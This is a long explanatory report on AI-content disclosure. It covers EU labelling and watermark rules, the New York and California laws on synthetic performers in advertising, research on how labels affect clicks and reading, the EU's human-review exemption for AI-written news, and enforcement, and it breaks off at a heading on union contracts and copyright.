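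Later papers have added more explanation than new testing. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the ACM experiment and several other studies to argue that guidelines alone don't change professionals' decisions, and points to gaps in developers' training and a lack of practical tools. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) cites research showing that such codes often lack guidance people can act on, which leaves companies open to "ethics-washing", or using ethical language to deflect criticism.

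The ACM experiment is probably more informative about broad principles than about detailed rules. An advertiser can follow the IAB's rule on invented presenters without better moral judgement, as long as it knows the rule and is willing to apply it. A principle such as "societal wellbeing" in the British guide is much closer to what the experiment tested.

### What codes do well

A trade body can change a code much faster than a parliament can change a law. The IAB replaced its framework after seven months. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the transparency rules for ordinary content didn't apply until August 2026. Fast revision can also lead to inconsistencies. PPC Land found that version 2 of the framework conflicted with the IAB's announcement of it on whether the EU had finalised its labelling icon.

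Codes can also include details that laws leave out. New York requires a conspicuous notice, while the IAB specifies how strongly the text must contrast with its background and tells advertisers to repeat a spoken notice if an audio ad lasts more than a minute. Designers can follow such instructions without legal advice on what counts as conspicuous.

Perhaps most usefully, other organisations can adopt a code and enforce it. The IAB recommends that advertisers write its disclosure rules into their contracts with agencies and suppliers. If the furniture chain did this, an unlabelled presenter would breach the contract, and the chain would have a remedy that the IAB lacks. In Britain, the ASA and the government helped develop the Advertising Association's guide, which the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) calls a "regulator-aligned benchmark" for companies' internal policies. ICAS, the international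 council for advertising self-regulation, likewise recommends that national bodies still writing their own rules use a new global guide.

Anyone who adopts a code also adopts the choices of the people who wrote it. The IAB's working group came from brands, agencies, publishers and technology platforms, which have an interest in requiring few labels, partly because labels can reduce clicks. The Advertising Association, however, plans to consult consumer representatives when it updates its guide. A furniture chain that copied the IAB's rules into its contracts would also copy the exemption for the actress's digital twin, and would need a stricter clause before it showed the ad in Paris.

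## Labels and marks: what disclosure adds and what it costs

The label the furniture chain would need in Paris tells viewers that AI made or altered what they see. It doesn't tell them whether the sofa is good or whether a lawyer checked the script. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues write in the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that disclosure informs people about the artificial origin of content and doesn't aim to tell them how trustworthy it is.

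Review and disclosure therefore deal with different problems. An editor can restore the condition missing from the Tucson summary, and a label can show readers that software wrote the summary. *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026) describes a study of AI image labels.

Readers sometimes treat an AI label as a sign that content is inaccurate. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false. This was probably because they assumed AI had done all the work. The opposite mistake is the "implied-truth effect", in which people find unlabelled content more credible because other content has a label. A false story written by a person could therefore seem more credible. PPC Land reports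 that the IAB gives this effect as one reason not to label everything.

### Hidden marks

Independent experts drew up the EU Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). About 190 companies and organisations, including Google and Meta, had signed it by the end of July. One half of the Code covers how AI developers should mark content for software to read, and the other covers how organisations that publish the content should label it for people.

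For images, audio and video, developers must use at least two kinds of mark. The first is signed metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture or sound that records that AI made or changed the content. Its digital signature lets software detect tampering. The second is a watermark, a pattern in the pixels or sound that people can't perceive. A copy that has lost its metadata may still have its watermark.

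Text in a PDF or Word document needs both metadata and a watermark too. Plain text on a website or in a chat can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs no mark. VG's AI-suggested headlines and many short news summaries are far below this threshold.

Some arithmetic shows why short text is hard to mark. In one common design, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary in half at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. A detector that has the key counts the favoured tokens, which would make up about 50% of ordinary writing. If the text has n tokens and a share s of them are favoured, the evidence for a watermark, in standard deviations, is

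2 × (s − 0.5) × √n.

Suppose 65% of the tokens are favoured. In a 200-token text, that share is about 4.2 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text, which would reach it by chance roughly once in 90,000 tests. In a 50-token text, it is only 2.1 standard deviations above the average, and unmarked text would reach it about once in 60 tests. A newspaper that tested every contributor's short items this way would soon wrongly accuse someone.

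Thorough editing also weakens the mark. If an editor replaces half the words in the 200-token text, the favoured share falls to about 57.5% and the evidence drops to 2.1 again. A detector may therefore miss the texts that people have worked on hardest. The worry that watermarks make AI writing worse seems less well founded. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts rejected it in August, when Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its model Claude.

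Signatories must also offer a free tool that detects their marks. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of files, but never journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or regulators. Because text watermarks are less reliable, a developer may restrict the detector for them to verified experts. The tool must show users whether a result is based on metadata, a watermark or something else.

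A tool like this finds only its own developer's content, so an editor with a suspicious photograph may have to try several. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can build a shared detector, agree on a common way for software to query their separate detectors, or mark content with a public "signpost" that points to the right detector.

Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the grace period for marking content ended on 2 December 2026 and covered only systems that were on the EU market before 2 August. The new duty does not cover the years' worth of unmarked AI images already in circulation by then. California is also relying more on hidden marks. A newly signed law, SB 1000, extends the state's AI Transparency Act to developers with fewer than a million monthly users and concentrates on disclosures embedded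 in the content, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026).

### Where marks fail

Metadata disappears when somebody takes a screenshot, and often when software compresses or re-saves a file. Watermarks last longer. Under the Code, they should survive cropping, compression, printing and scanning, and even paraphrase, as far as is technically feasible. The Code sets no maximum error rate, and developers test their marks against their own benchmarks until common ones exist.

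People can also remove marks on purpose. Signatories' terms of use must forbid removing metadata, but Bontcheva and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee downstream users will comply. Developers of open-source models only have to mention good practice in the documentation. A forger could copy a mark onto a genuine photograph to make it look fake, and the Code lists copying among the attacks that developers should test for.

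The absence of a mark is weak evidence that a person made something. Suppose 500 of 1,000 images on a website are AI-generated and marks survive on 400 of them. Then 100 of the 600 unmarked images, or one in six, are AI-generated. If the implied-truth effect is real, viewers would trust those 100 a little more than if no images were marked. Forensic tools look for traces of AI in unmarked content, but the Code makes them optional because they weren't yet mature enough to meet its standards.

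Even a mark that survives may never reach the audience. PPC Land reports that platforms can turn metadata into a visible label mainly for content made with their own tools. An advertiser could submit a properly marked video and have it run without a label. Under the IAB's framework, the advertiser would still be responsible. Google also left the duty to disclose with the advertiser when it added an AI label setting to five of its advertising products in July 2026.

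### Visible labels

The EU offers three free icons. One contains just the letters "AI", another adds the word "generated" for content that AI made entirely, and the third adds "modified" for content that AI only changed. Companies may design their own labels, but under the Code these must have the capital letters "AI" as their main element, unless national language laws require another abbreviation.

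The Commission tested icon designs on people in several EU countries. All the designs were easy to notice, but those with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clearer. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* also reports that adding text improved recognition. The Code reports these results without sample sizes or scores, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. People asked about an icon in a test also probably look at it more closely than people scrolling on a phone.

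AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, told the Code's drafters that the proposed label served mainly as a warning and didn't explain how AI was used. The words "generated" and "modified" partly address this criticism, but they don't show whether an edit tidied a photograph's background or changed a face. The Code encourages publishers to add such details.

Where the label goes matters as much as its design. People must be able to recognise it immediately, without clicking on anything. On a video, it appears at the beginning, after every interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals, because some viewers join late and others see only a clip. Audio needs a short spoken notice at the start. Text on matters of public interest needs a label only if it has had no proper review, and the label belongs at the top or near the headline. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines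 For AI Labelling* (2026) gives examples that would not comply, such as a note buried in the footer or a label that flashes up for a second. It also notes that using the official icon doesn't by itself prove compliance.

Films and other evidently creative works are subject to a lighter disclosure rule, so that a label doesn't spoil them. A cinema could put the notice on the ticket or in the opening credits. The furniture chain can't qualify for this rule by calling its advertisement a short film, because the Commission's guidelines exclude persuasive commercial content.

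### New York's law, step by step

New York's law on synthetic performers applies only if an advertisement meets several conditions, the first of which is that it contains a synthetic performer. Digital Policy Alert summarises the definition as a digital asset, created or modified by a computer, generative AI or a software algorithm, that is intended to give the impression of a human performance. This seems broad enough to include older computer animation if the figure looks real and isn't recognisable as an actual person.

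The second condition, according to Jablon and Malouf (2026) in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next*, is that the advertiser actually knows about the synthetic performer. A furniture chain that wrote the prompt itself knows, but one that bought a finished video from an agency without asking how the agency made it might not. This requirement protects honest buyers, but it also gives careless ones a reason not to ask.

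Third, the advertisement must not fall under the exceptions for audio, translation and creative works. If it then runs without a conspicuous notice, the advertiser faces a penalty of $1,000, and $5,000 for each later violation. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so viewers can complain but can't sue. Net Influencer, citing Bloomberg Law, reported around the beginning of September that the attorney general's office was already receiving complaints, but didn't mention any penalties.

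Advertising lawyers have criticised the law from both sides. Samantha Rothaus of Davis+Gilbert objects to the exception for AI-generated voices, since "voice-over performers are performers too". She also finds it unclear whether a partly visible body or a background crowd requires a notice. Robert Freund, who runs his own firm, doubts that viewers are harmed merely because somebody in an ad looks real and isn't. His objection is strong for a silent model sitting on a sofa but much weaker for a presenter who recommends the sofa, because viewers may take the recommendation as a real person's opinion.

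### How California's law differs

California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 1050, on 31 August 2026. The governor has since signed it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version, lists it as non-urgent. Such bills normally take effect on the following 1 January, which would be 1 January 2027.

The Californian law covers voices as well as figures, but only when the synthetic performer is prominent. A performer is prominent if it demonstrates or illustrates the product in the foreground, narrates, or delivers the sales message. The law includes suggested wording for the notice, such as "no human performer is depicted". It treats a missing notice as a breach of the state's laws on false advertising and unfair competition, rather than setting a small fixed penalty. Jablon and Malouf think this could make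 it easier for private parties to sue.

The three laws can produce different answers for slightly different versions of the sofa advertisement.

| Version of the ad | New York | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented woman presents the sofa | Notice | Notice | Unclear |
| Radio ad with an invented voice | No notice | Notice | Unclear |
| Invented people in the background only | Unclear | No notice | Unclear |
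| Realistic digital twin of a known actress | No notice | No notice | Notice |

The EU column is mostly unclear because an invented person may not count as a deepfake. A company that advertises in all three places will probably find it simplest to label every version. Hawaii passed a law nearly identical to New York's in July, so advertisers have another American state to track.

### Misleading advertisements with and without labels

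Laws against misleading advertising apply whether or not a company has labelled or reviewed an ad. If the invented presenter tells viewers that the sofa relieves back pain, the furniture chain needs evidence for the claim either way.

Regulators applied this principle long before generative AI. In 2011, Britain's Advertising Standards Authority banned a Lancôme foundation ad with a retouched photograph of Julia Roberts because L'Oréal, Lancôme's owner, had not shown that the retouching didn't exaggerate what the product could do. The same reasoning would apply to an AI-generated face in a foundation ad, because the question is what the image leads buyers to expect of the product.

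An ad in which every claim is true can still break New York's law if it lacks the required notice. Advertisers have to get both the claims and the label right, and the person who checks the claims may not be the person who decides on the label.

### Where the 31.5% figure comes from

The best-known estimate of how much an AI label hurts an ad is a 31.5% fall in clicks. The IAB relies on it to argue against labelling every use of AI, and NYU Stern gives it in a summary of "The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness", by Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose. The paper's abstract, reproduced by Compass Lexecon (2025) under the same title, puts the reduction at "up to 31.5%", which is more cautious than most retellings.

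MBI Deep Dives' *Digital Advertising's "Bitter Lesson" Moment* describes two tests of ads made or altered with AI. The researchers started with real advertisements from a beauty retailer, then used image generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E to alter some of them and create others from scratch. In the first test, nearly 700 people looked at the ads and rated how likely they were to buy the products. In the second, the researchers ran the ads for cosmetics brands on Google's display network for four months and counted the clicks.

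Dataïads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025* gives the click rates. Dataïads sells AI advertising tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its numbers closely match the published percentages.

| Ad | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Human-made, no label | 3.73% |
| Entirely AI-generated, no label | 4.44% |
| AI-made or AI-altered, labelled | 2.56% |

The 31.5% is the gap between the first row and the last. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* confirms that the comparison is with unlabelled human-made ads. The figure therefore reflects differences in both images and labels. An advertiser that already has an AI-generated ad would want to know how adding a label would affect its clicks. If labelled AI-generated ads also had a click rate of 2.56%, the label would cut the rate from 4.44% to 2.56%, or by about 42%. That is only a rough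 guess, because the 2.56% seems to include AI-altered ads too.

The laboratory test gives cleaner evidence of the direction of the effect, because people rated identical images lower when they knew that AI had made them. The size of the effect for other products is much less certain. Cosmetics buyers may care unusually strongly about whether a face is real, and a label on an ad for sofas or insurance could matter less. The field test also measured clicks, not purchases, so the label may have put off many people who would never have bought anything.

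### Why an advertiser might leave the label off

A label that reduces sales gives advertisers a reason to ignore a voluntary code. An advertiser that cared only about money would leave the label off whenever

views × fall in click rate × value of a click > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty.

Suppose the sofa ad gets a million views, a label lowers the click rate by 1.17 percentage points, as in the table, and a click is worth 50 cents to the furniture chain. The label then loses the chain 11,700 clicks, worth $5,850, which is more than New York's $5,000 penalty for a repeat violation, even if the state is certain to catch the chain. If the chance of a $1,000 penalty is one in ten, the expected penalty is $100, and the chain gains that much by omitting the label for about 17,000 views. The state might count several violations in one campaign, and the value of a click is an assumption,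 but the penalty is clearly small beside the budget of a national campaign. By contrast, the EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying it amounts to an expected penalty of at least €15,000.

The IAB's framework sets no penalty, so the right-hand side of the formula is zero unless a contract, a platform or the company's reputation adds something. Competition makes the problem worse. If the furniture chain labels its presenter and a rival doesn't, the rival keeps its clicks and may even look more honest. Companies that follow the code then lose clicks, while the viewers it should protect still see plenty of unlabelled ads.

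Advertisers may also overestimate how much their customers like AI-generated ads. In research by the IAB and Sonata Insights, 82% of advertising executives believed that consumers felt positive about such ads, but only 45% of Gen Z and Millennial consumers did. This 37-point gap has widened since 2024. The comparison isn't exact, because the executives were judging consumers in general and the survey asked only younger ones. Older consumers might well be less enthusiastic, which would make the true gap larger. An executive who thinks that customers like AI ads may not consider it deceptive to leave the label off.

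However, in the same research, 73% of the young consumers said that knowing an ad was AI-made would either make them more likely to buy the product or make no difference. But people are poor at predicting their own behaviour, and the figure combines those who would welcome AI with those who don't care. The click data are limited, but more persuasive on this point.

A stronger counter-argument is that hiding AI use can also hurt publishers and advertisers. Raptive, which manages advertising for publishers, surveyed 3,000 American adults and found that when readers suspected AI had written something, their trust fell by nearly half and their willingness to consider products advertised next to it fell by 14%. *AI in Disguise* (Netzer, 2026) similarly found that AI-generated images drew more clicks than human-made ones only if they didn't look like AI. It used 4,633 "sibling ads", which the same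 advertisers ran under identical conditions.

A label should therefore do little harm to an ad that viewers already recognise as artificial. It probably does the most harm to a convincing fake, because viewers learn something from it. Unfortunately, the IAB's materiality test is meant for these convincing fakes and requires labels on them, so advertisers have the strongest financial reason to break the rule where it is most relevant.

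Many advertisers might accept a disclosure rule if it also bound their competitors. In a survey by the research firm Advertising Perceptions, 72% wanted industry standards for disclosure, although only 17% thought every use of AI needed disclosing. A law can remove the disadvantage of disclosing AI use if the state enforces it against companies that don't comply.

### Labels on news articles

Prajod and colleagues tested whether notices disclosing AI use make news harder to read. They recruited 40 people at a research campus in Amsterdam and recorded their eye movements as they read articles of 250 to 300 words, which ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles with no notice. Half then read articles with a one-line notice, and the other half read the same articles with a detailed one.

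The researchers had told participants to read the notice first. They excluded six of the 40 (15%) from the analysis because they still failed to notice or read it in at least one session. Four more had gaps in their eye-tracking data. The share who miss a notice is presumably higher among ordinary readers outside the laboratory, who haven't been told to read it.

Readers paid more attention when the notice was one line than when it was detailed, although one-line notices contained far fewer words. Their eyes rested on the page for about 19% longer in total and made about 18% more jumps. With no notice, both figures fell in between. The difference between one-line notices and none was clear only for lifestyle articles, and only in how long readers' eyes rested on the page. Readers didn't report more effort with either kind of notice, and their pupils, which widen when people think hard, stayed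 the same size.

Prajod and colleagues suggest that a short notice leaves readers with an unanswered question, so they search the article for signs of AI. That may be right, but the wording could also be the cause. One short notice described AI as having added "an extra layer to the editing process", which would puzzle almost anyone. The groups were also small, with eye movements recorded from 30 people in all, and most participants knew a good deal about AI.

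In interviews, 22 of the 34 remaining participants preferred the detailed notice, but six said people would skip something so long, as they do with cookie banners. Fifteen suggested a short notice that readers could expand. This seems a sensible compromise, although the experiment didn't test it. Prajod and colleagues also point to earlier studies in which detailed notices reduced readers' trust, so a newspaper that explains its use of AI more fully may lose subscribers.

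Unlike the short notices, the detailed ones also told readers that a person had reviewed the article before publication, which could explain why people looked at the text less closely. In fact, the researchers had used the largely AI-written articles unchanged, except for deleting a paragraph when an article ran too long, and readers could not have learned this from the page.

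## When human review counts under EU law

In the EU, a newspaper that properly reviews an AI-written article doesn't have to tell readers that AI wrote it. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires a label on AI-generated or AI-altered text that informs the public on matters of public interest. This duty doesn't apply if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

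Article 50(4) does not require publishers to review AI-written articles, because they can label them instead. Labels may reduce readers' trust in a publisher, which gives it a reason to review the articles, but also to claim a review that hardly took place.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) set out what counts as review. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a publisher could still argue for a more generous reading.

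### Which texts need a label

The rule covers a text only if it is published, informs the public and concerns a matter of public interest. The Commission considers a text published if a fairly large, indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. A memo on a company's internal network doesn't qualify. Matters of public interest can be local, and they include politics, public services, justice, health, the environment and consumer safety, as well as economic, scientific or cultural developments that may be the subject of public debate.

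The Commission's first example closely resembles the Tucson summary. A newspaper's website carries an AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision. The summary needs a label unless somebody reviews it, even though a person wrote the article. The rule also covers a lifestyle website if AI alters parts of an article comparing how diets affect a disease.

Most creative writing falls outside the rule. An AI-generated fantasy novel needs no label because nobody publishes it to inform the public about matters of public interest. The thriller script falls outside the rule for the same reason, and also because the studio doesn't publish it.

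Advertising copy and product descriptions are also outside the labelling requirement, as long as they make no claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The furniture chain could publish an AI-written description of a soft blue sofa without a review or a label. If the description also said that the sofa relieves back pain, it might need one or the other.

The rule also doesn't cover a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user, because nobody else can see it. This excludes some of the texts that editors can't check in advance, such as the answers VG's chatbot used to give. A separate rule requires the chatbot's provider to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

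### What the reviewer has to do

For the Commission, too, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines a text's substance and, at a minimum, checks its facts. The alternative is editorial control, which means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds and exercises that power in practice.

According to the Commission, checking spelling or grammar doesn't count as human review, and neither does automated review or quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the substance. Having an editorial policy isn't enough on its own.

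| Case | Label needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI summary of an article on a council decision, with no review | Yes | It informs the public on a matter of public interest |
| AI summary of an article, under the editor-in-chief's control | No | The publisher also holds editorial responsibility |
| AI articles that another AI reviews and a person checks for grammar | Yes | Nobody has examined the substance |
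| Self-published AI book on climate change, with no competent review | Yes | The subject is of public interest |
| AI translation of a human-written article, with human review | No | A person has reviewed the translation itself |
| AI-generated fantasy novel | No | It doesn't inform the public on such matters |
| AI-altered product description with no health, safety or sustainability claims | No | It is outside the rule |

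One AI checking another doesn't count as human review, which matters most to newsrooms that automate their checks. If VG were in the EU, it couldn't qualify for the exemption through its second model, however many bad headlines that model rejected, but it could through the journalist who checks the headlines afterwards.

The Commission's definition doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who wrote the prompt. A climate scientist who used AI to write the climate book could presumably check it, take legal responsibility for it and publish it without a label. Nicholas De Leon, who drafts, checks and approves his own council reports in Tucson, would probably also qualify. The definition is lenient, since people tend to rely too much on drafts they requested, but a stricter rule would exclude many one-person publications.

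Fact-checking is also a low minimum, because it can miss an omission such as the condition in Tucson. An editor who examined the summary's substance ought to notice it, but the Commission doesn't mention omissions. The exemption also depends on how the publisher reviewed the text, so an editor who checks an article properly but misses an error still meets the review requirement.

In one of the Commission's favourable examples, AI-generated public safety warnings qualify if a public official approves them before they go out. This is harder to reconcile with the Commission's own rule, because the example doesn't mention fact-checking and the Commission rejects cursory approval elsewhere. The Commission probably assumes that the official knows whether a flood warning, for example, is accurate, but somebody approving a dozen warnings during a storm may have little time to check.

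The publisher must also meet the second condition, editorial responsibility, which extends to the review itself. An individual, an editorial board or the publishing company can hold this responsibility. The Commission wants the name and contact details of the responsible person, company or office to be easy to find, for example in a website's legal information. An anonymous website would fail this condition even if its owner checked every sentence.

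### AI changes after sign-off

A publisher loses the exemption if AI makes any substantive change to a text after the editor has signed it off, even if the review was sound. The Commission treats text that AI has modified, added to or reworded at that stage as AI-generated or AI-altered.

People can disagree about which changes are "substantive". Removing a double space presumably is not, but software that shortens the headline "Council renews task force, with conditions" to fit a phone screen may drop "with conditions" and change the meaning. For the same reason, the rule can also apply to a human-written article if AI shortens or translates it after the editor has finished.

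The translation example suggests that a second review restores the exemption. Bergens Tidende's routine would qualify, because a reporter and an editor check the AI-generated short version after the full story is finished. An online publisher that reviews its articles carefully and then lets software rewrite the headlines overnight would have to check the headlines again or label them. The publisher may not realise this if its editors don't work with the people who run the headline software.

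### Why review doesn't exempt a deepfake

The exemption for human review covers only text, so a deepfake needs a label even if a person has approved it. There is some logic to this, since an editor can correct false statements in a text, but a deepfake is still fabricated after review.

The guidelines largely settle whether the invented woman in the sofa advertisement is a deepfake. The Commission reads "existing persons" in the Act's definition to include people who could plausibly exist, and it specifically mentions realistic AI-generated avatars and personas. On that reading, the advertisement needs a label if viewers could take her for a real presenter. An invented voice that recommends the sofa on the radio probably needs one on the same basis. A court could still prefer the Act's narrower wording.

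Much AI-made advertising falls outside the definition of a deepfake. The Commission's examples are mice arguing about cheese and a real car in front of an AI-generated background, as long as the picture doesn't mislead buyers about the car. An AI-generated picture of a sofa for sale would be a deepfake if it could mislead buyers, for instance by making the fabric look better than it is.

A lighter rule applies to works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. It lets a film with a de-aged actor, for example, carry its notice in the credits. Film-makers often don't need a notice at all, because the Commission doesn't normally regard AI-generated backgrounds and special effects as deepfakes.

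Advertisements seldom qualify for the lighter rule, which exists to protect freedom of expression and the arts. The Commission excludes content that is exclusively commercial and recognisable as such. Two of its examples closely resemble the sofa advertisement: a teleshopping-style video in which simulated people use a product, and a video of a synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product. Both videos involve creative choices, but their purpose is to sell something, and viewers may believe that a real person has tried the product.

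The Commission accepts that, despite this exclusion, an advertisement may be evidently creative or fictional in certain situations, depending on a case-by-case assessment. A perfume advertisement in which a de-aged actor fights a dragon might qualify. The furniture chain would have a weak case, because its presenter sits on the sofa and recommends it.

The chain may not have to add the label itself, however. A company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether and how the agency uses AI isn't a deployer, so the duty falls on the agency. If the chain specifically asked for an AI-generated presenter, it would find it harder to argue that it had made no such decision.

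### What the Code of Practice asks for

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice lists tasks for those relying on the exemption for reviewed text. Under Commitment 4, newspapers, broadcasters and other media companies can apply their existing procedures if they already follow editorial standards and answer to a regulator or self-regulatory body.

All other signatories must have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and an overview of the organisational measures and staff assigned to review. Bontcheva and colleagues add that signatories don't have to document individual reviews, but may choose to record more.

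In its guidelines, the Commission says that an editorial policy alone does not count as review, yet the Code mainly calls for an editorial policy. The two fit together awkwardly but do not strictly contradict each other, because the policy has to ensure that adequate review takes place. Bontcheva and colleagues also state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

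The gap may matter a good deal in practice because, according to the Commission, authorities will concentrate on whether signatories have carried out the Code's measures. An authority can read a policy, look up a name and count the staff, but it can't read a record of how an editor checked the council summary, because the Code doesn't require one. This supervision has the same weakness as the checklists Langer and colleagues describe.

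The Code's wording also leaves a smaller gap. Under the Act, a publisher can omit the label only if the text has been reviewed and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. But the Code defines the texts it covers as those with neither review nor a responsible person. Read literally, its labelling measures would not cover an unreviewed article from a company that had named a responsible editor. The drafters can hardly have intended this, and the Act would still require a label.

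The European Commission suggests that publishers who don't sign the Code compare their own measures with it and explain any gaps. These publishers can expect more requests for information, and the Commission says each national authority will assess their measures individually. A publisher active in several countries could therefore get different answers about the same human review.

### How could anyone prove that a review was cursory?

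A publisher has no claim to the exemption if its software publishes articles at night when nobody is working, or if the publisher can't name anyone responsible. These cases should be easy to prove, but it is much harder to prove that an editor who pressed "approve" didn't think about the article.

An authority could begin by calculating how much time editors have to review each article. Suppose a website publishes 300 AI-written articles a day and its policy lists two editors, who each work 450 minutes a day. They have at most three minutes per article, which is hardly enough to check the facts in a report on a long council meeting. The Code's overview of staff provides the staffing side of this calculation.

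A short review time is weaker evidence of a cursory review when the reviewer already knows the material, as reporters at Bergens Tidende do when they check summaries of their own stories. An authority that treated every quick approval as cursory would penalise this arrangement, which is one of the better ones.

Published errors are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they don't show how many drafts were faulty. If an authority finds 18 faulty articles, the editors may have caught 2 of 20 faulty drafts, which suggests they barely looked, or 27 of 45, which suggests they worked fairly hard.

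If the publisher has kept its drafts, the authority can compare them with the published versions. Suppose one draft in ten needs a fix, as at Bergens Tidende, and the editors approved 50 in a row without changing a word. If faults occur independently, the chance that none of the 50 needed a fix would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. That would be strong evidence that the editors were not reviewing the drafts properly, but a publisher with better drafts could approve 50 unchanged even after careful review.

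Even if the drafts are gone, a strong watermark in a long published text may still suggest that nobody rewrote much of it, because heavy editing weakens watermarks. An editor could still have checked the facts closely and found nothing to change.

Market surveillance authorities' usual powers don't help much in checking whether a person reviewed AI-generated content. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can monitor systems remotely and see a provider's documentation, data sets and source code. These powers suit an investigation of faulty software, but a model's source code can't show whether an editor read an article. An authority would probably learn more from a former editor's testimony.

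Compulsory records would help somewhat, but an editor who approves articles without reading them can also tick a box saying they were reviewed. A record that kept the AI's draft, the published version and the time between them would be harder to fake. The best evidence would come from putting deliberate errors in drafts and checking whether editors catch them, but neither the guidelines nor the Code requires such a test.

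### Why the duty is so light

Press freedom is the main argument for trusting publishers. An authority that could demand proof of how a newspaper had checked an article could use that power against one it disliked. In the BKM press release *Neue Transparenzpflichten für KI in Deutschland* (2026), Wolfram Weimer, the German government's culture and media commissioner, presents the exemptions as protecting the freedom of art and the press. He had argued within the government for a workable version.

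Records could also expose confidential sources. A note that an editor had confirmed a claim with "the deputy head of the planning office" would help a mayor trying to find the source of a leak. Bontcheva and colleagues write that Commitment 4 must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of journalistic sources. Protecting sources is a good reason not to require records, although they don't give it as the reason.

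A third argument is cost, since a two-person local newspaper can't afford a compliance department. The Code lets publishers fit their policies to their size and resources. German states also asked the Commission to interpret Article 50 in a way that doesn't disproportionately burden established media, according to a document from the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's state parliament.

These arguments are strongest against detailed records that an authority could inspect at any time, and weaker against a simple log of who approved each AI-written text and when. Such a log need not name any source, and if each entry took 15 seconds, logging 20 summaries a day would take a newsroom five minutes.

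They also don't explain why companies outside journalism get the same relief. A listed company that uses AI to write its sustainability report has no journalistic sources to protect. Yet it can avoid a label if competent staff review the report, and the Code doesn't require it to document that review. The EU could have asked such companies for records while exempting newspapers. The present rule is simpler, but it extends a privilege meant for the press to businesses that need it less.

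### Fines, supervisors and complaints

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A local publisher with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000, while a media group with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was deliberate. The Commission says they may reduce a fine for a company that has followed the Code.

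Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, which can also investigate on its own initiative. Readers will seldom have such grounds, since an unlabelled AI-written article looks like any other. Rival publishers and former employees are more likely to have them. Signatories of the Code must also investigate substantiated reports of missing or incorrect labels and fix any breaches without undue delay.

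The Commission's AI Office supervises a deployer's labels only if that deployer also provides both the AI system and the underlying model, so nearly all publishers answer to national authorities. Many countries were slow to appoint them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that tracks the Act, found in June that nine of the 27 member states had designated both authorities the Act requires, twelve had made some progress, and six had designated none.

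In Germany, the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, is to be the central office for complaints under the Act, according to slides from the Institute of European Media Law (EMR (2026)). But German media law keeps the state at a distance from the press and broadcasting. A draft treaty between the states, described in a paper of the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, would therefore give supervision of the media to the independent state media authorities. They know how newsrooms work, which should help them recognise a poor human review.

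According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed the Code by 18 November 2026, and 219 of them had signed the part on labels and human review. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft had signed only the part on machine-readable marks. The news outlets that signed are mostly Lithuanian and Greek, including Delfi, 15min and Dimokratia. Other newspapers may see little reason to join, since they can rely on their existing editorial procedures without signing. Greece was one of the six countries that had no authority in June.

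Advertising is better represented. Dentsu announced in August that it was the first global advertising holding company to sign, and seven local McCann agencies have also signed. For these companies, the rules on deepfakes probably matter more than Commitment 4, because the text rule doesn't cover most advertising copy.

No authority appears to have announced a fine or a decision under Article 50(4) by early December 2026, four months after the rule took effect. That is a short time for an investigation, so the lack of decisions is weak evidence of how well publishers comply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of the Act's enforcement. Until an authority decides a case, publishers have only the Commission's examples for judging how much checking is enough.

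## Union contracts and copyright as sources of binding human involvement

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's rule on AI-written text. Some American publishers and studios must still involve people in AI-generated work, because a union contract requires it or because they would otherwise lose copyright. Neither requirement depends on a regulator, since a union can take a breach of its contract to arbitration and anyone accused of copying a work can argue that no person wrote it.

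### Credit and pay for screenwriters

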